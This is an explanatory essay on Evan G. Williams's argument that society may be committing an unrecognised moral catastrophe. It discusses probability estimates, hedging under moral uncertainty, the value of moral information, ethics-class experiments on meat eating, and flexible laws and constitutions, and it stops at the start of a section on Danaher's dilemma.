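# Evan G. Williams on how to respond to a possible ongoing moral catastrophe

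## The problem Williams sets out to solve, and why case-by-case caution fails

The philosopher Evan G. Williams uses the phrase "ongoing moral catastrophe" to mean a grave and widespread wrong that a society commits without knowing it. Williams, who teaches at the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh, set out the idea in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015), a twelve-page article in the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*. Williams argues in the first half that liberal Western society, and American society in particular, is probably committing such a wrong, and considers in the second half what people should do about it before anyone knows what it is.

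Williams calls wrongdoing catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. It must be serious, so if the wrong is a harm to people, the harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. It must be large in scale, which rules out a single wrongful execution. And many members of society must share responsibility for it. In the case of American slavery, Williams holds responsible even people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced, and anyone who opposed slavery less actively than they should have. The victims suffer what Williams calls a material catastrophe, while the "moral" catastrophe befalls the perpetrators, who lose their claim to anyone's admiration.

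Williams's argument requires that people can do wrong while living up to their own standards, so he assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever a person or society believes. He also denies that morality always excuses innocent mistakes, which a realist could still believe. His example is a Nazi who sincerely believed, after a life of warped experiences, that the regime's crimes would improve the human condition. Williams holds that sincerity might lessen the punishment such a person deserves, but that the life was still a moral failure. It doesn't matter to him whether the underlying mistake is moral (such as believing that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus) or factual (such as believing that all Jews belong to a conspiracy). Readers who do excuse innocent mistakes can still accept most of the later argument, since the victims' losses would be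 reason enough to find and stop the practice causing them.

### Two arguments that a catastrophe is under way

Williams argues inductively from history that we probably have moral blind spots. Nearly every past society had grave ones, including needless wars, routine torture, and systematic oppression on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Many of the people responsible thought well of themselves. The Romans took pride in being civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, while still crucifying people and owning slaves. Williams thinks we are in much the same position, aware of our moral progress but not of how much remains to be made. If some generation does eventually reach a fully correct morality, Williams expects its parents to have come very close already. Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, which suggests that ours is not that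 generation.

Williams is not a historian and offers the history as an impression, but few readers will dispute it. His assumption that the present resembles the past is weaker, as John Danaher points out in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Danaher thinks it would be arrogant to reply that our understanding of morality is now complete, given how unsure many people are about eating meat or giving to charity. A more modest objection is that anyone who condemns the past already supposes that we have improved on it, so the past rate of error probably overstates ours. That seems right, but it only slightly weakens the argument, because a society that has corrected most of its great wrongs could still be committing another.

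The disjunctive argument rests on the number of separate ways to go wrong, not on history. Williams asks readers to imagine that all their favourite causes have triumphed, and then to consider what could still be wrong on a scale of about a million serious victims a year, roughly the rate at which the Nazis killed Jews during the Holocaust. People could be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms those who have it, how binding a promise is, punishment, or how much they owe the very poor or future generations. Some of these possible errors reach that scale on modest assumptions. For example, Americans slaughter a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that slaughter alone is as wrong as killing a million people a year.

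Suppose, then, that someone is 95% confident on each of 15 such issues that current practice is not catastrophic. If the issues are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, that person's confidence of being right on all 15 should be 0.95 multiplied by itself 15 times:

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

That leaves a 54% chance of at least one catastrophic error, even though each practice, taken singly, looks fairly safe.

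This result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent, as Linch (2019) notes in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*. If no two of the errors could occur together, their probabilities would add up, and the chance of at least one would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, so that one meant all 15, the chance of at least one would be only 5%. With these inputs, the chance must fall between 5% and 75%, however the errors are related.

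Williams regards the 54% figure, which assumes that the errors are independent, as conservative, partly because many of them exclude each other. We cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But if the 15 errors form seven opposing pairs with one left over, and the pairs are independent of each other, the chance of at least one error rises only to 55%. A tendency for errors to occur together, which would lower the chance of at least one, could matter more. Williams considers only the extreme form of this, a systematic reason (such as the falsity of moral realism) that would rule out every catastrophe at once. Milder forms are easy to find. For example, people who underrate their duties to strangers will probably go wrong on both world poverty and foreign tyranny.

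Williams also thinks that a full list would have well over 15 items and that some of them are much likelier than 5%. Thirty independent items, each with a 5% chance of being an error, give a 79% chance of at least one error, while fifteen at 1% give 14%. Danaher asks anyone who prefers the lower probabilities how they can be so confident, given that people have made such errors before. That is a fair question, but it doesn't establish a number, and the argument supports "quite likely" better than a specific percentage.

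The estimate matters because Williams holds that the more likely a grave error is, the more a society should be willing to sacrifice for earlier change. If the sacrifice should be proportional to the probability, someone who estimates 5% should accept about a tenth of the sacrifice that someone who estimates 54% should. This is easy to miss in the second half of the paper, where Williams stipulates that a catastrophe is under way. Readers who put the odds lower have to scale down the recommendations.

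### Hedging against one wrong at a time

Deciding how to respond to a wrong that nobody has identified is partly a problem of moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right or valuable rather than about ordinary facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a government that knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect present and future people but does not know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's.

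A natural response is hedging, which means acting to limit the damage if a particular belief turns out to be false. Drivers who are unsure whether they have enough fuel fill the tank when they can. Williams's moral example is someone who is unsure whether animals matter morally but goes vegan anyway, to avoid sharing responsibility for their exploitation if they do matter. Hedging makes sense whether the doubt is factual (how sentient these animals are) or moral (how much sentience it takes to deserve serious concern).

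MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with Harry, a diner who thinks animals probably do not matter. If he eats meat and is mistaken, he commits a grave wrong. If he eats the vegetarian dish and animals do not matter, he enjoys his dinner a little less. The small chance of a grave wrong outweighs the large chance of a small loss. In their terms, Harry should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of how strongly each moral theory favours an option, weighted by his confidence in each theory.

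Some philosophers deny that moral doubts should count in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* names Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, who hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on their beliefs about those principles. Weatherson objects that hedgers care about rightness as such, when they should care about the people and animals at stake. The common answer is that nobody can easily find out what the true principles are, and everyone has to decide somehow. Williams sides with those who take moral doubt into account. He accepts that hedging can be sensible in a particular case, but doubts that a society can deal with its unknown catastrophe by hedging issue by issue.

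Case-by-case caution fails partly because on many issues we could be wrong in either direction. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars and shedding blood without justification, or too few and abandoning oppressed peoples to tyrants, so no number of wars avoids both risks. The same is true of abortion. If fetuses have as much right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for decades. If they have no moral significance, then a million or so women each year go through with accidental pregnancies, often with great harm to their education and careers, presumably because their culture has wrongly taught them that they should.

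A blog post also titled *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* restates Williams's two arguments but draws a case-by-case lesson from them. Its writer doubts that abortion is murder but would strongly support a cheap way to greatly reduce the number of abortions, reasoning that even a 5% chance of mass killing is alarming. This reasoning works for measures like better contraception, but not for those that press women to continue pregnancies they would rather end, because such measures raise the risk of the opposite wrong.

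Hedges also compete for resources. Money that goes into doing as much as possible for the environment is no longer there to feed the starving. MacAskill and colleagues find this competition even in Harry's dinner. They start from an estimate that about $3,200, given to the right charity, does as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A strict vegetarian diet would have to cost only $1.53 a week extra, over forty years, to use up that sum. If Harry has a strong duty to help the poor, he might do better to eat whatever is cheapest and donate the difference. There is an opposing risk here too: buying beef or lamb leads farmers to raise more animals, some of them with fairly happy lives, and on some moral views it is good to bring such lives into existence. (For factory-farmed chicken, MacAskill and colleagues think that the case for abstaining is basically right.)

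Even the size of the risk Harry runs is open to dispute. On an ordinary view, human welfare might count 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, while on a rival view the two count equally. The rival view could make them equal either by raising the value of animal welfare to the human level or by lowering the value of human welfare to the animal level. On MacAskill and colleagues' illustrative figures, Harry should give up chicken once he is about 1% confident in the rival view if it raises the value of animal welfare, but only once he is about 99% confident if it lowers the value of human welfare.

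These problems weaken the hope that "play it safe" could settle hard moral questions. They are less damaging to the practice of weighing the risks on each side and putting limited resources where they count most. MacAskill and colleagues still favour that practice, but conclude that it requires careful work on how credible each moral view is. Williams's remaining objection is more fundamental, because people cannot weigh a possibility that no one has thought of.

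To show how strange such a possibility might be, Williams considers the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Most people assume that it unites them in a single consciousness, but it might instead let a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other. America would then contain 300 million slaves whose frustration and boredom no one has tried to relieve. Williams does not present this as likely. People could in principle hedge against it now that someone has described it, but they cannot hedge against equally strange possibilities that no one has described.

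### Why doing as little as possible is no safer

If hedging against particular wrongs falls short, people might try to reduce their risk of committing any wrong by minimising their impact on the world. Williams imagines them doing only what survival required, keeping those activities as uniform as possible, avoiding anything with long-term repercussions, and perhaps even letting themselves go extinct. Living this way might well lower their chance of committing some counterpart of murder or slavery.

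But some possible catastrophes are failures of positive duties, which require people to help or to make things better, rather than negative duties, which forbid harm. By Williams's count, over a billion people are desperately poor or horribly oppressed. If the rich owe them much more aid than they now give, a society would commit a catastrophe by withdrawing from the world. It would also stop making the progress that might improve its conduct later, so its children would be as ignorant as their parents and would go on failing in the same duties.

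This would not persuade someone who was certain that only active harm can be catastrophic. On that view, extinction would end the danger for good if it came about without anyone harming anyone. But few people are that certain, and for everyone else the minimal life means risking a great deal on one moral theory, so it is hard to call it cautious.

Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, draws a bleaker conclusion. He argues that if acting and not acting can both be catastrophic, every course carries moral risk, including any remedy Williams could propose, and that such pervasive uncertainty is paralysing. To find a way forward, Williams looks for what all the remedies have in common. Whatever the catastrophe turns out to be, people will first have to recognise that what they are doing is wrong, since otherwise they would be making random social changes, which are as likely to do harm as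 good. Then they will have to change course. They can prepare for both steps now, without knowing which wrong they are looking for. They can speed up intellectual and moral progress to help them recognise the wrong, and keep the wealth and legal freedom they will need to change course.

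## Finding the wrong: intellectual and moral progress as an urgent priority

### What it takes to recognise a wrong

Williams uses dolphins to show how many separate discoveries it can take to recognise one wrong. Suppose that killing a self-aware being unnecessarily is always wrong. To recognise that its fishing was wrong, a society would have to learn this principle and also discover that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them, and that people could be fed without those nets. Only the principle belongs to moral theory, and the rest is work for scientists and engineers. Williams's proposal therefore extends beyond philosophy to most science, some engineering and a good deal of art and literature, as ways of learning what options people have and what those options involve.

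The discoveries do no good until people combine them. Suppose a philosopher knows the principle, a scientist knows about dolphins' minds, and an engineer knows how to design a net that doesn't harm dolphins. The dolphins will go on dying until the three talk to one another and their conclusion reaches the fishermen, or a legislature with the power to regulate fishing.

Williams wants a "marketplace of ideas" in which correct moral principles, true scientific claims and useful inventions outcompete bad ones and spread to everyone, or at least to those who take part in society's decisions. He fears that we have no such marketplace. Nearly all experts accept evolution and human-caused climate change, yet many laypeople and elected legislators reject them, and many still believe the debunked claim that childhood vaccines cause autism. Williams expects that a moral theory would meet the same resistance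 if experts could agree on one, which they have not yet done.

That last point may be more damaging than Williams allows. We can tell that the market in scientific ideas is failing by comparing public opinion with expert opinion. We have no comparable check in ethics, so it would be hard to know whether a reform was spreading good moral ideas or merely attractive ones.

For policy detail, Williams refers readers to "Social Moral Epistemology", a 2002 article by the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Social epistemology is the study of which institutions and practices help or hinder people in forming true beliefs and passing them on, including, for example, whether adversarial or inquisitorial trials are better at finding the truth. Buchanan wants applied ethics to include the part of this study that bears on morality. His later article *Philosophy and public policy* (2009) argues that practical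 ethics, as philosophers usually conceive it, neglects how false factual beliefs subvert morality. On this view, people with sound principles can still support injustice because they are wrong about the facts. *Knowing what justice means and being committed to it*, a reply to Buchanan, questions how well anyone can understand justice if they fail to recognize actual injustice. Either way, teaching better moral principles would not be enough, which supports Williams's decision to include factual knowledge.

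Williams asks readers to imagine Genghis Khan with nuclear missiles, and concludes that technical knowledge can do serious harm unless moral wisdom grows with it. This is in tension with his call for new discoveries "of every kind", even though he adds that discoveries in ethics matter most. A general push for faster research could increase a society's technical power faster than its moral understanding. Anyone who takes the warning seriously has a reason to put ethics first when it competes with technical research for money.

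### The "War on Our Own Backwardness"

It was worth fighting wars to end slavery and to stop the Holocaust. Williams reasons that if the unrecognised catastrophe is probably of similar size, then ending it also warrants sacrifices on the scale of a war. He calls this effort a "War on Our Own Backwardness" and lists some measures to contemplate:

- People could live more austerely, which would free resources for science and education.
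- They could accept less privacy, so that researchers could collect more social and psychological data.
- Medicine could concentrate on keeping people productive for as long as possible, and do less to prolong the lives or relieve the suffering of the elderly and dying.
- Schools could concentrate on finding and developing the most talented children, and stop trying to get every mediocre student into a four-year college.

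Williams would consider these measures only if there were reason to believe that they would speed up progress. His case for them rests on benefits that people do not yet recognise, the social changes they will make once they understand why those changes matter, and not on the benefits they already expect from progress. He compares the sacrifices involved with those of abolition. White Southerners before the Civil War were right that abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life, but they were mistaken in thinking that these harms could outweigh the importance of ending slavery.

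Williams acknowledges that preparing to end a catastrophe is not the same as ending it, and that preparation alone would not make anyone blameless. He argues that people should prepare because they will then probably behave better later. He admits that this is "a bit of a consequentialist premise", since consequentialists judge actions by their results. To show that non-consequentialists can accept it too, he describes a man who is becoming mentally ill and has homicidal thoughts. The man foresees that he will commit murder unless he gets psychiatric help, but he could ignore the problem and go shopping. A strict deontologist, who judges actions by whether they break moral rules, could say that the man does nothing wrong until he commits the murder. Williams thinks that most people, including most deontologists, would say that he has to try to prevent his own future crime.

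That seems right, but we can't infer much from it about how much a society should sacrifice. The man knows what he is likely to do and where to find help, and he has to give up only a shopping trip to get it. Williams is asking a society to give up much more, without knowing what wrong it is committing or what would stop it.

The comparison with war has a similar weakness. People who fought against slavery or Nazism knew whom they were trying to free, and could expect victory to free them. Nobody can say whom a more austere society would rescue, or how it would know that it had won. A large enough stake can still justify a long shot. Suppose there is a 54% chance of a catastrophe with a million victims a year (the figures from Williams's disjunctive argument), and that some programme has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending it ten years early. The programme would then spare 54,000 victims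 in expectation:

0.54 × 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 54,000

That would be worth a great deal, but the one-in-a-hundred chance is invented. If the chance were one in a million, the programme would spare about five people on average. The size of the catastrophe can't justify a war-scale effort without some evidence that the effort would work. Williams requires such evidence but doesn't supply it, because he regards how to speed up progress as outside the scope of his paper.

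Some of the measures would also harm people we can identify now. If doctors did less to relieve the suffering of the dying, many people would die in more pain. Williams thinks extreme measures may be justified in the short run, but he concedes that they might be among the wrongs a later society has to reverse. Danaher similarly worries that every remedy carries moral risks of its own. This worry has much less force against modest steps, such as funding more ethics research or testing which institutions help people correct their mistakes. Such steps might also produce the evidence needed to justify larger sacrifices.

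### What moral information is worth

MacAskill and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much a decision-maker should give up for moral progress. They define moral information as anything that should change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. They value it the way decision theorists value factual information, such as a weather forecast.

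The calculation uses expected choiceworthiness, the weighted average from the example of Harry's dinner. If someone has confidence C₁ in one moral theory and C₂ in another, and CW₁(A) and CW₂(A) measure how strongly each theory favours option A, then the expected choiceworthiness of A is:

EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A)

Each additional theory adds a term to the calculation. A piece of moral information is worth the expected choiceworthiness of the decision a person would make with it, minus that of the decision they would make without it. So, leaving aside benefits like peace of mind, information is worthless to someone who would do the same thing whatever they learned.

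In their main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away and two possible grants. One would buy malaria nets, which provide one extra year of healthy life (a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY) for every $100. The other would support campaigns for cage-free eggs, which let 3,800 hens live outside cages for every $100. The leader is 99% confident that living outside cages does the hens no good that matters morally, and has 1% credence that it is worth a hundredth of a QALY per hen.

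The nets would provide 100,000 QALYs. The campaigns would help 380 million hens, which would be worth 3.8 million QALYs if the hens matter. At 1% credence that they do, the campaigns' expected value is 38,000 QALYs, so given her present beliefs she should buy the nets.

Suppose that she could find out for certain whether the hens matter. There is a 99% chance that the answer would not change her decision, and a 1% chance that she would switch to the campaigns and do an extra 3.7 million QALYs' worth of good. The information is therefore worth 37,000 QALYs. Since the nets provide a QALY for $100, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it on top of the $10 million she gives away, which would be 27% of her total spending. If her budget were fixed at $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million on finding out how to use the other $7.3 million.

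But moral inquiry never produces certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for a leader who consults the philosophical literature and thinks the majority opinion there is right only some of the time.

| How often the literature is right | Chance that it favours the hens | Her credence in the hens if it does | Value of consulting it (QALYs) | Share of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
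| 100% | 1% | 100% | 37,000 | 27% |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 23,400 | 19% |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |

(For the 90% case the book gives 18.5%, but its own figures come to about 19%.)

The value falls quickly because the leader starts out so doubtful. Even if the literature is right 90% of the time, eleven out of twelve verdicts in favour of the hens would be false alarms. The campaigns would be the better grant only if her credence rose above about 2.6%. If the literature is right less than about 73% of the time, it cannot raise her credence that far, so she would buy the nets whatever she read.

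These numbers are invented, as the authors say, but they show that Williams's proposal depends on how reliable moral inquiry is and whether anyone acts on the results. The lack of consensus among ethicists is a reason to doubt that moral inquiry is reliable. And if there were only a 50% chance that the foundation's leader would follow the answer, even perfect information would be worth half as much to her.

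MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate the value of further inquiry from how often past study has changed their moral views and how much difference the changes made. This suits Williams's problem well, because people can estimate how often inquiry changes their views without knowing which view will change next. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that such changes of mind might reflect overconfidence in new arguments. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also keep people from changing their minds when they should.

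In another of their examples, a student named Sophie is choosing between a career that would help her family and one that would help people in poor countries. On their figures, she should be willing to spend over sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics if that would tell her for certain how to weigh the two. They don't conclude that she should study for that long, since she might learn most of what she needs in a few years. Likewise, in Williams's war, the scale of the possible wrong limits how much effort progress could be worth, but progress may take far less.

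Current spending is low. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that probably less than 0.05% of the world's annual product, or roughly $60 billion, goes directly to the question of what we ought to do. This rough upper limit is based partly on Britain, whose research councils spent about £300 million, or 0.04% of government spending, on the humanities and social sciences. Most such research is not about ethics.

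Extra money would achieve little if ethics cannot make progress or if nobody listens to philosophers. Williams thinks pessimism on either point is far too hasty. He accepts that the median moral philosopher may have almost no impact, but argues that the average impact is very high because a few have had so much. He mentions Locke's influence on the American Revolution, Mill's on women's suffrage, Marx's on socialism and communism, and Singer's on the animal rights movement. These examples are good evidence that philosophical ideas can reach decision-makers, but weaker evidence that the better ideas prevail, since few readers will think all of these influences were good.

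### Whether moral argument changes conduct

Researchers have tested on a small scale whether moral argument affects what people do. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch a video. The other did the same with an article on charitable giving. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat afterwards, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

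The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other group. The effect seems to have lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students eating a little less meat, and only one student appeared from the receipts to have become vegetarian.

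Other results from the same experiment were less encouraging. When students received restaurant vouchers, only 10% of those who used them chose a meal without meat, whichever group they were in. The students who read that luxury spending is wrong were also less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid such spending. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the argument may have backfired.

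It was also unclear what had changed the students' behaviour. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a larger part. In their follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the three taught the material to 730 students and showed half of them a film with footage from factory farms. They had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others who had not taken the classes. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases among those taught, and hardly changed among the others. With the film it fell from 30% to 21%, and without it from 30% to 25%, which was barely statistically significant. Students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut back about as much as those with vegetarian assistants, so the assistants' example was probably not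 the main cause.

Giving people reasons seems to work better than just telling them what to do. In an online experiment, Balafoutas and Rezaei (2022, *Moral suasion and charitable giving*) had people receive a message from another participant before deciding whether to donate to charity. Arguments from consequences or from duty raised the donation rate, but simply telling people to donate did not.

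A broader review suggests that the classroom results may be unusually good. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised studies, with about 87,000 participants in total, that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. On average, the interventions reduced consumption by 0.07 standard deviations, a very small effect, and appeals to animal welfare reduced it by only 0.03. After the researchers corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, the overall effect was 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

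Long exposure to moral argument may not help much either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors. The measures included giving to charity, answering students' emails and, for German professors in the 1930s, joining the Nazi party.

Small effects can still matter when enough people change. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if Americans ate 3% less meat, the industry would rear and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. But none of these experiments tests whether discussion favours true moral ideas over false ones. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better. They measured whether teaching moves people towards a conclusion experts already favoured,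 and similar methods might spread a mistaken conclusion just as well.

The experiments also measure what people do as consumers, but a society can end a practice by law. Discussing *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, an online summary of the review, one of the researchers points out that people will support bans on practices whose products they happily consume. If so, food receipts may understate what moral argument can achieve. Persuading enough voters and legislators to protect dolphins would suffice, even if Williams's fishermen remained unconvinced.

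## Stopping the wrong: savings, adaptable design and laws that can be changed

Once people recognise a catastrophe, they still have to dismantle the practices behind it, build replacements and pay any restitution they owe. A society that cannot do this promptly will knowingly go on committing the wrong. Williams therefore wants societies to develop flexibility, the material and legal ability to change course soon after deciding that they should. He considers this urgent "in much the way that stopping the Nazis" was.

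### Saving for moral emergencies

A society that is struggling to survive cannot afford much reform, because almost every social change has transition costs. Williams imagines Americans discovering that animals have rights and deciding to become vegan. Half a million meat-processing workers would have to retrain, farmers would have to grow vegetables instead of animal feed, and households and restaurants would have to find lawful, nourishing menus. Vegan farming might prove more efficient in the long run, but only a society that could absorb the short-term losses would see that benefit. A prosperous society could also better afford to compensate anyone it had wronged.

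Governments stockpile strategic resources in case of war. Williams thinks we should save for "moral emergencies" in the same way, instead of running up huge debts and trusting richer future generations to pay them off.

Britain faced such an emergency when it abolished slavery. In 1833 Parliament passed a law to free more than 760,000 enslaved people and allocated £20 million to compensate their owners. Bennett and Anson (2025), in *The Compensation Agency Business*, put this at about 5% of gross national product and 40% of the Treasury's annual tax income. The government had not saved the money, so it borrowed £15 million through a group of City bankers and issued new government stock for the other £5 million. It was already deep in debt. A post on Bond Vigilantes, an investment firm's blog, titled *The 2nd largest bailout in British history and its economic effects*, puts the national debt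 in 1835 at 155% of GDP, with half of government spending going to service it.

Britain did roughly what Williams warns against and could still pay, because having lenders' trust mattered more than having savings. A country with weaker credit might have found no lenders, so Williams's advice could still be sound for most governments. But the British case suggests that governments should preserve their ability to raise money quickly.

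The payment also went to the wrong people. The Tax Justice Network (2020), a campaign group, points out that those who had been enslaved received nothing. Many had to keep working for their former owners without pay, under an "apprenticeship" system that lasted until 1838. Having the wealth to pay compensation did not lead Parliament to compensate the victims.

Compensation was a small part of what Britain gave up. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives, most of them to disease. Compensation averaged 0.09% of national income a year over those sixty years, and the naval, diplomatic and legal effort averaged 0.05%. Nearly all the rest was lost trade and more expensive sugar. The items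 add up to 1.95%, slightly more than the paper's total. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850, while rivals went on using slaves.

A savings fund could cover a single payment, but hardly sixty years of lost trade. To bear that loss, a country needs an economy that can do without some of its income and politicians who are willing to give it up. Opponents of the naval patrols tried to end them because of the expense. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on the parliamentary votes, which found that support for the patrols came mainly from principled opposition to the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape attribute that commitment less to concern for foreigners than to a religious movement to root out corruption in English society, and they think coalition politics was decisive at several points. A country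 can't store up such convictions and coalitions in advance as it can money.

Linch doubts that the world as a whole can save as Williams wants. Individuals save by investing, and governments save by buying other governments' debt or investing in private companies. But these are claims on somebody else, and the world as a whole has nobody else to collect from. A reader of Linch's summary replied in 2023 that a government can save by keeping its debt low, which leaves room to borrow in a crisis. The reader guessed that this justified only about five percentage points less debt, since governments could also raise taxes or cut other spending then.

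That reply works for a single government, but a whole society has to save in the form of equipment, skills and knowledge. For example, developing better meat substitutes now would make a later move to veganism cheaper. Some of the research Williams wants for the sake of progress would then also serve as saving, so the two halves of his proposal would compete for money less than they first appear to. Both would still compete with helping people in need today.

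### Towns that only work for cars

A rich society can also be inflexible without noticing. Williams describes American towns with homes and businesses too far apart for walking, no paths for pedestrians or cyclists, and residential cul-de-sacs that no bus could serve efficiently. Nobody minds, because everybody has a car. But if people discovered they had to give up private cars, perhaps because of pollution or road deaths, they would have to rebuild these towns almost completely. Williams calls this "a critical design flaw". He wants designers of everything from cities to small appliances to treat ease of modification as a major aim, one that will sometimes outweigh even safety or environmental impact.

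No design is flexible enough for every change. Planners can design a town to cope without cars because someone has already suggested that cars might have to go, but they can't design for a change that no one has imagined. Williams himself raises this objection to hedging against one wrong at a time. Some features do help with a wide range of changes. Connected streets can carry cars, buses or bicycles, and a building with movable walls can become a school or a clinic. Such features are worth having when they are cheap. When they are expensive or make a town less safe, the drawbacks are certain, while the benefit depends on a discovery that may never come. Williams's claim that flexibility should sometimes outweigh safety therefore needs more support than he gives it.

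### Laws that bind later lawmakers

Even a society with the money and infrastructure for reform may have laws that forbid it. Williams's main example is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 as Southern states were seceding. If enough states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred any later amendment on the subject. Williams understands why Congress wanted it, since it might have prevented the Civil War. But he argues that even supporters of slavery should have recognised that they might be wrong, and should have preferred a disastrous war to an irrevocable commitment.

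*The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* lists several clauses of this kind that are still in force, including ones that protect federalism in Brazil, political pluralism in Portugal and the national flag in Turkey.

Williams is also suspicious of entrenchment that stops short of this. Entrenchment means deliberately making a law hard for later decision-makers to change. The Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition, banned alcohol directly instead of just giving Congress the power to control it. A later Congress and President who had seen the results and thought the ban a mistake therefore could not end it by ordinary legislation. Williams finds it hubristic for legislators to overrule successors who will know more than they do.

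The country repealed Prohibition in 1933, within fifteen years of ratifying it, so this entrenchment delayed change without preventing it. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865, which bans slavery, is a more awkward case for Williams. Like Prohibition, it imposes a ban directly instead of leaving the matter to Congress, so Williams's reasoning would apply to it equally, yet few people would want a bare majority to be able to repeal it.

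Williams would rather have legislatures make their policies easy to change, for example with sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The people who decide on renewal will have lived under the law and can judge it by its results. Thomas Jefferson went much further and wanted every constitution, and most other laws, to expire after nineteen years. He estimated that most of the adults alive at any one time would be dead nineteen years later.

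A sunset clause forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but it can't make them decide thoughtfully. Congress renewed the temporary parts of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 several times, and let the 1994 ban on assault weapons expire in 2004. We can't tell from either outcome alone whether legislators had weighed the evidence or merely followed the politics of the moment. A sunset clause also means that if the legislature is deadlocked, the law expires instead of staying in force, whether it is good or bad. That makes sunset clauses more attractive for experimental policies, such as a ban on alcohol, than for laws that protect an unpopular minority.

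### Whether flexible constitutions do better

Research on constitutions gives Williams some support. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. A related statistical study, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, covers 185 countries since 1789 and finds that ease of amendment is among the features that most affect how long a constitution lasts. It estimates that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of reaching the age of fifty, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Leaders who cannot lawfully change a constitution tend to discard it.

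Norway's 1814 constitution is one of the longest-lived, and Norwegians have amended it 316 times. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, credit its survival largely to this flexibility. Amendments admitted Jews to the country in 1851 and gave all women the vote in 1913. These are the sort of moral corrections Williams has in mind, though even under this flexible constitution Norway kept Jews out for 37 years.

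Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, helps to explain why. Across 94 democracies, he finds that strict amendment rules lead to fewer significant amendments, while lenient rules permit such amendments but may not lead to them. Ginsburg and Melton had concluded from 790 constitutions that the rules make no significant difference and that a country's amendment habits matter more. Tsebelis replies that they measured those habits by how often the country had amended its previous constitution, which obscures the effect of the rules. If he is right, flexibility is necessary for major reform but not sufficient.

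A constitution's survival is also a poor measure of its justice. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run for re-election. In the study of lifespans, these amendments count as successes for flexibility because the constitutions survived, but someone who values limits on power may see them as failures.

The evidence on rights is less direct, and it complicates the cases for both entrenchment and flexibility. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) examined six political rights. It found that rights to form organisations, such as unions and political parties, improve protection in practice because the organisations have the means and motive to defend themselves. Individual rights had no such effect. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2025) argues that adding rights can give governments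 excuses to ignore the ones they dislike. *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?* (Metelska-Szaniawska, Gutmann and Voigt) studied 175 countries since 1900 and found that governments comply better with their constitutions after adopting new ones, while amendments have no significant effect. None of these studies compares how well rigid and flexible constitutions protect rights, but together they suggest that a constitution's wording matters less than whether anyone can enforce it.

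### Danaher's dilemma

John Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, thinks Williams's remedies fail whether moral uncertainty is pervasive or limited.

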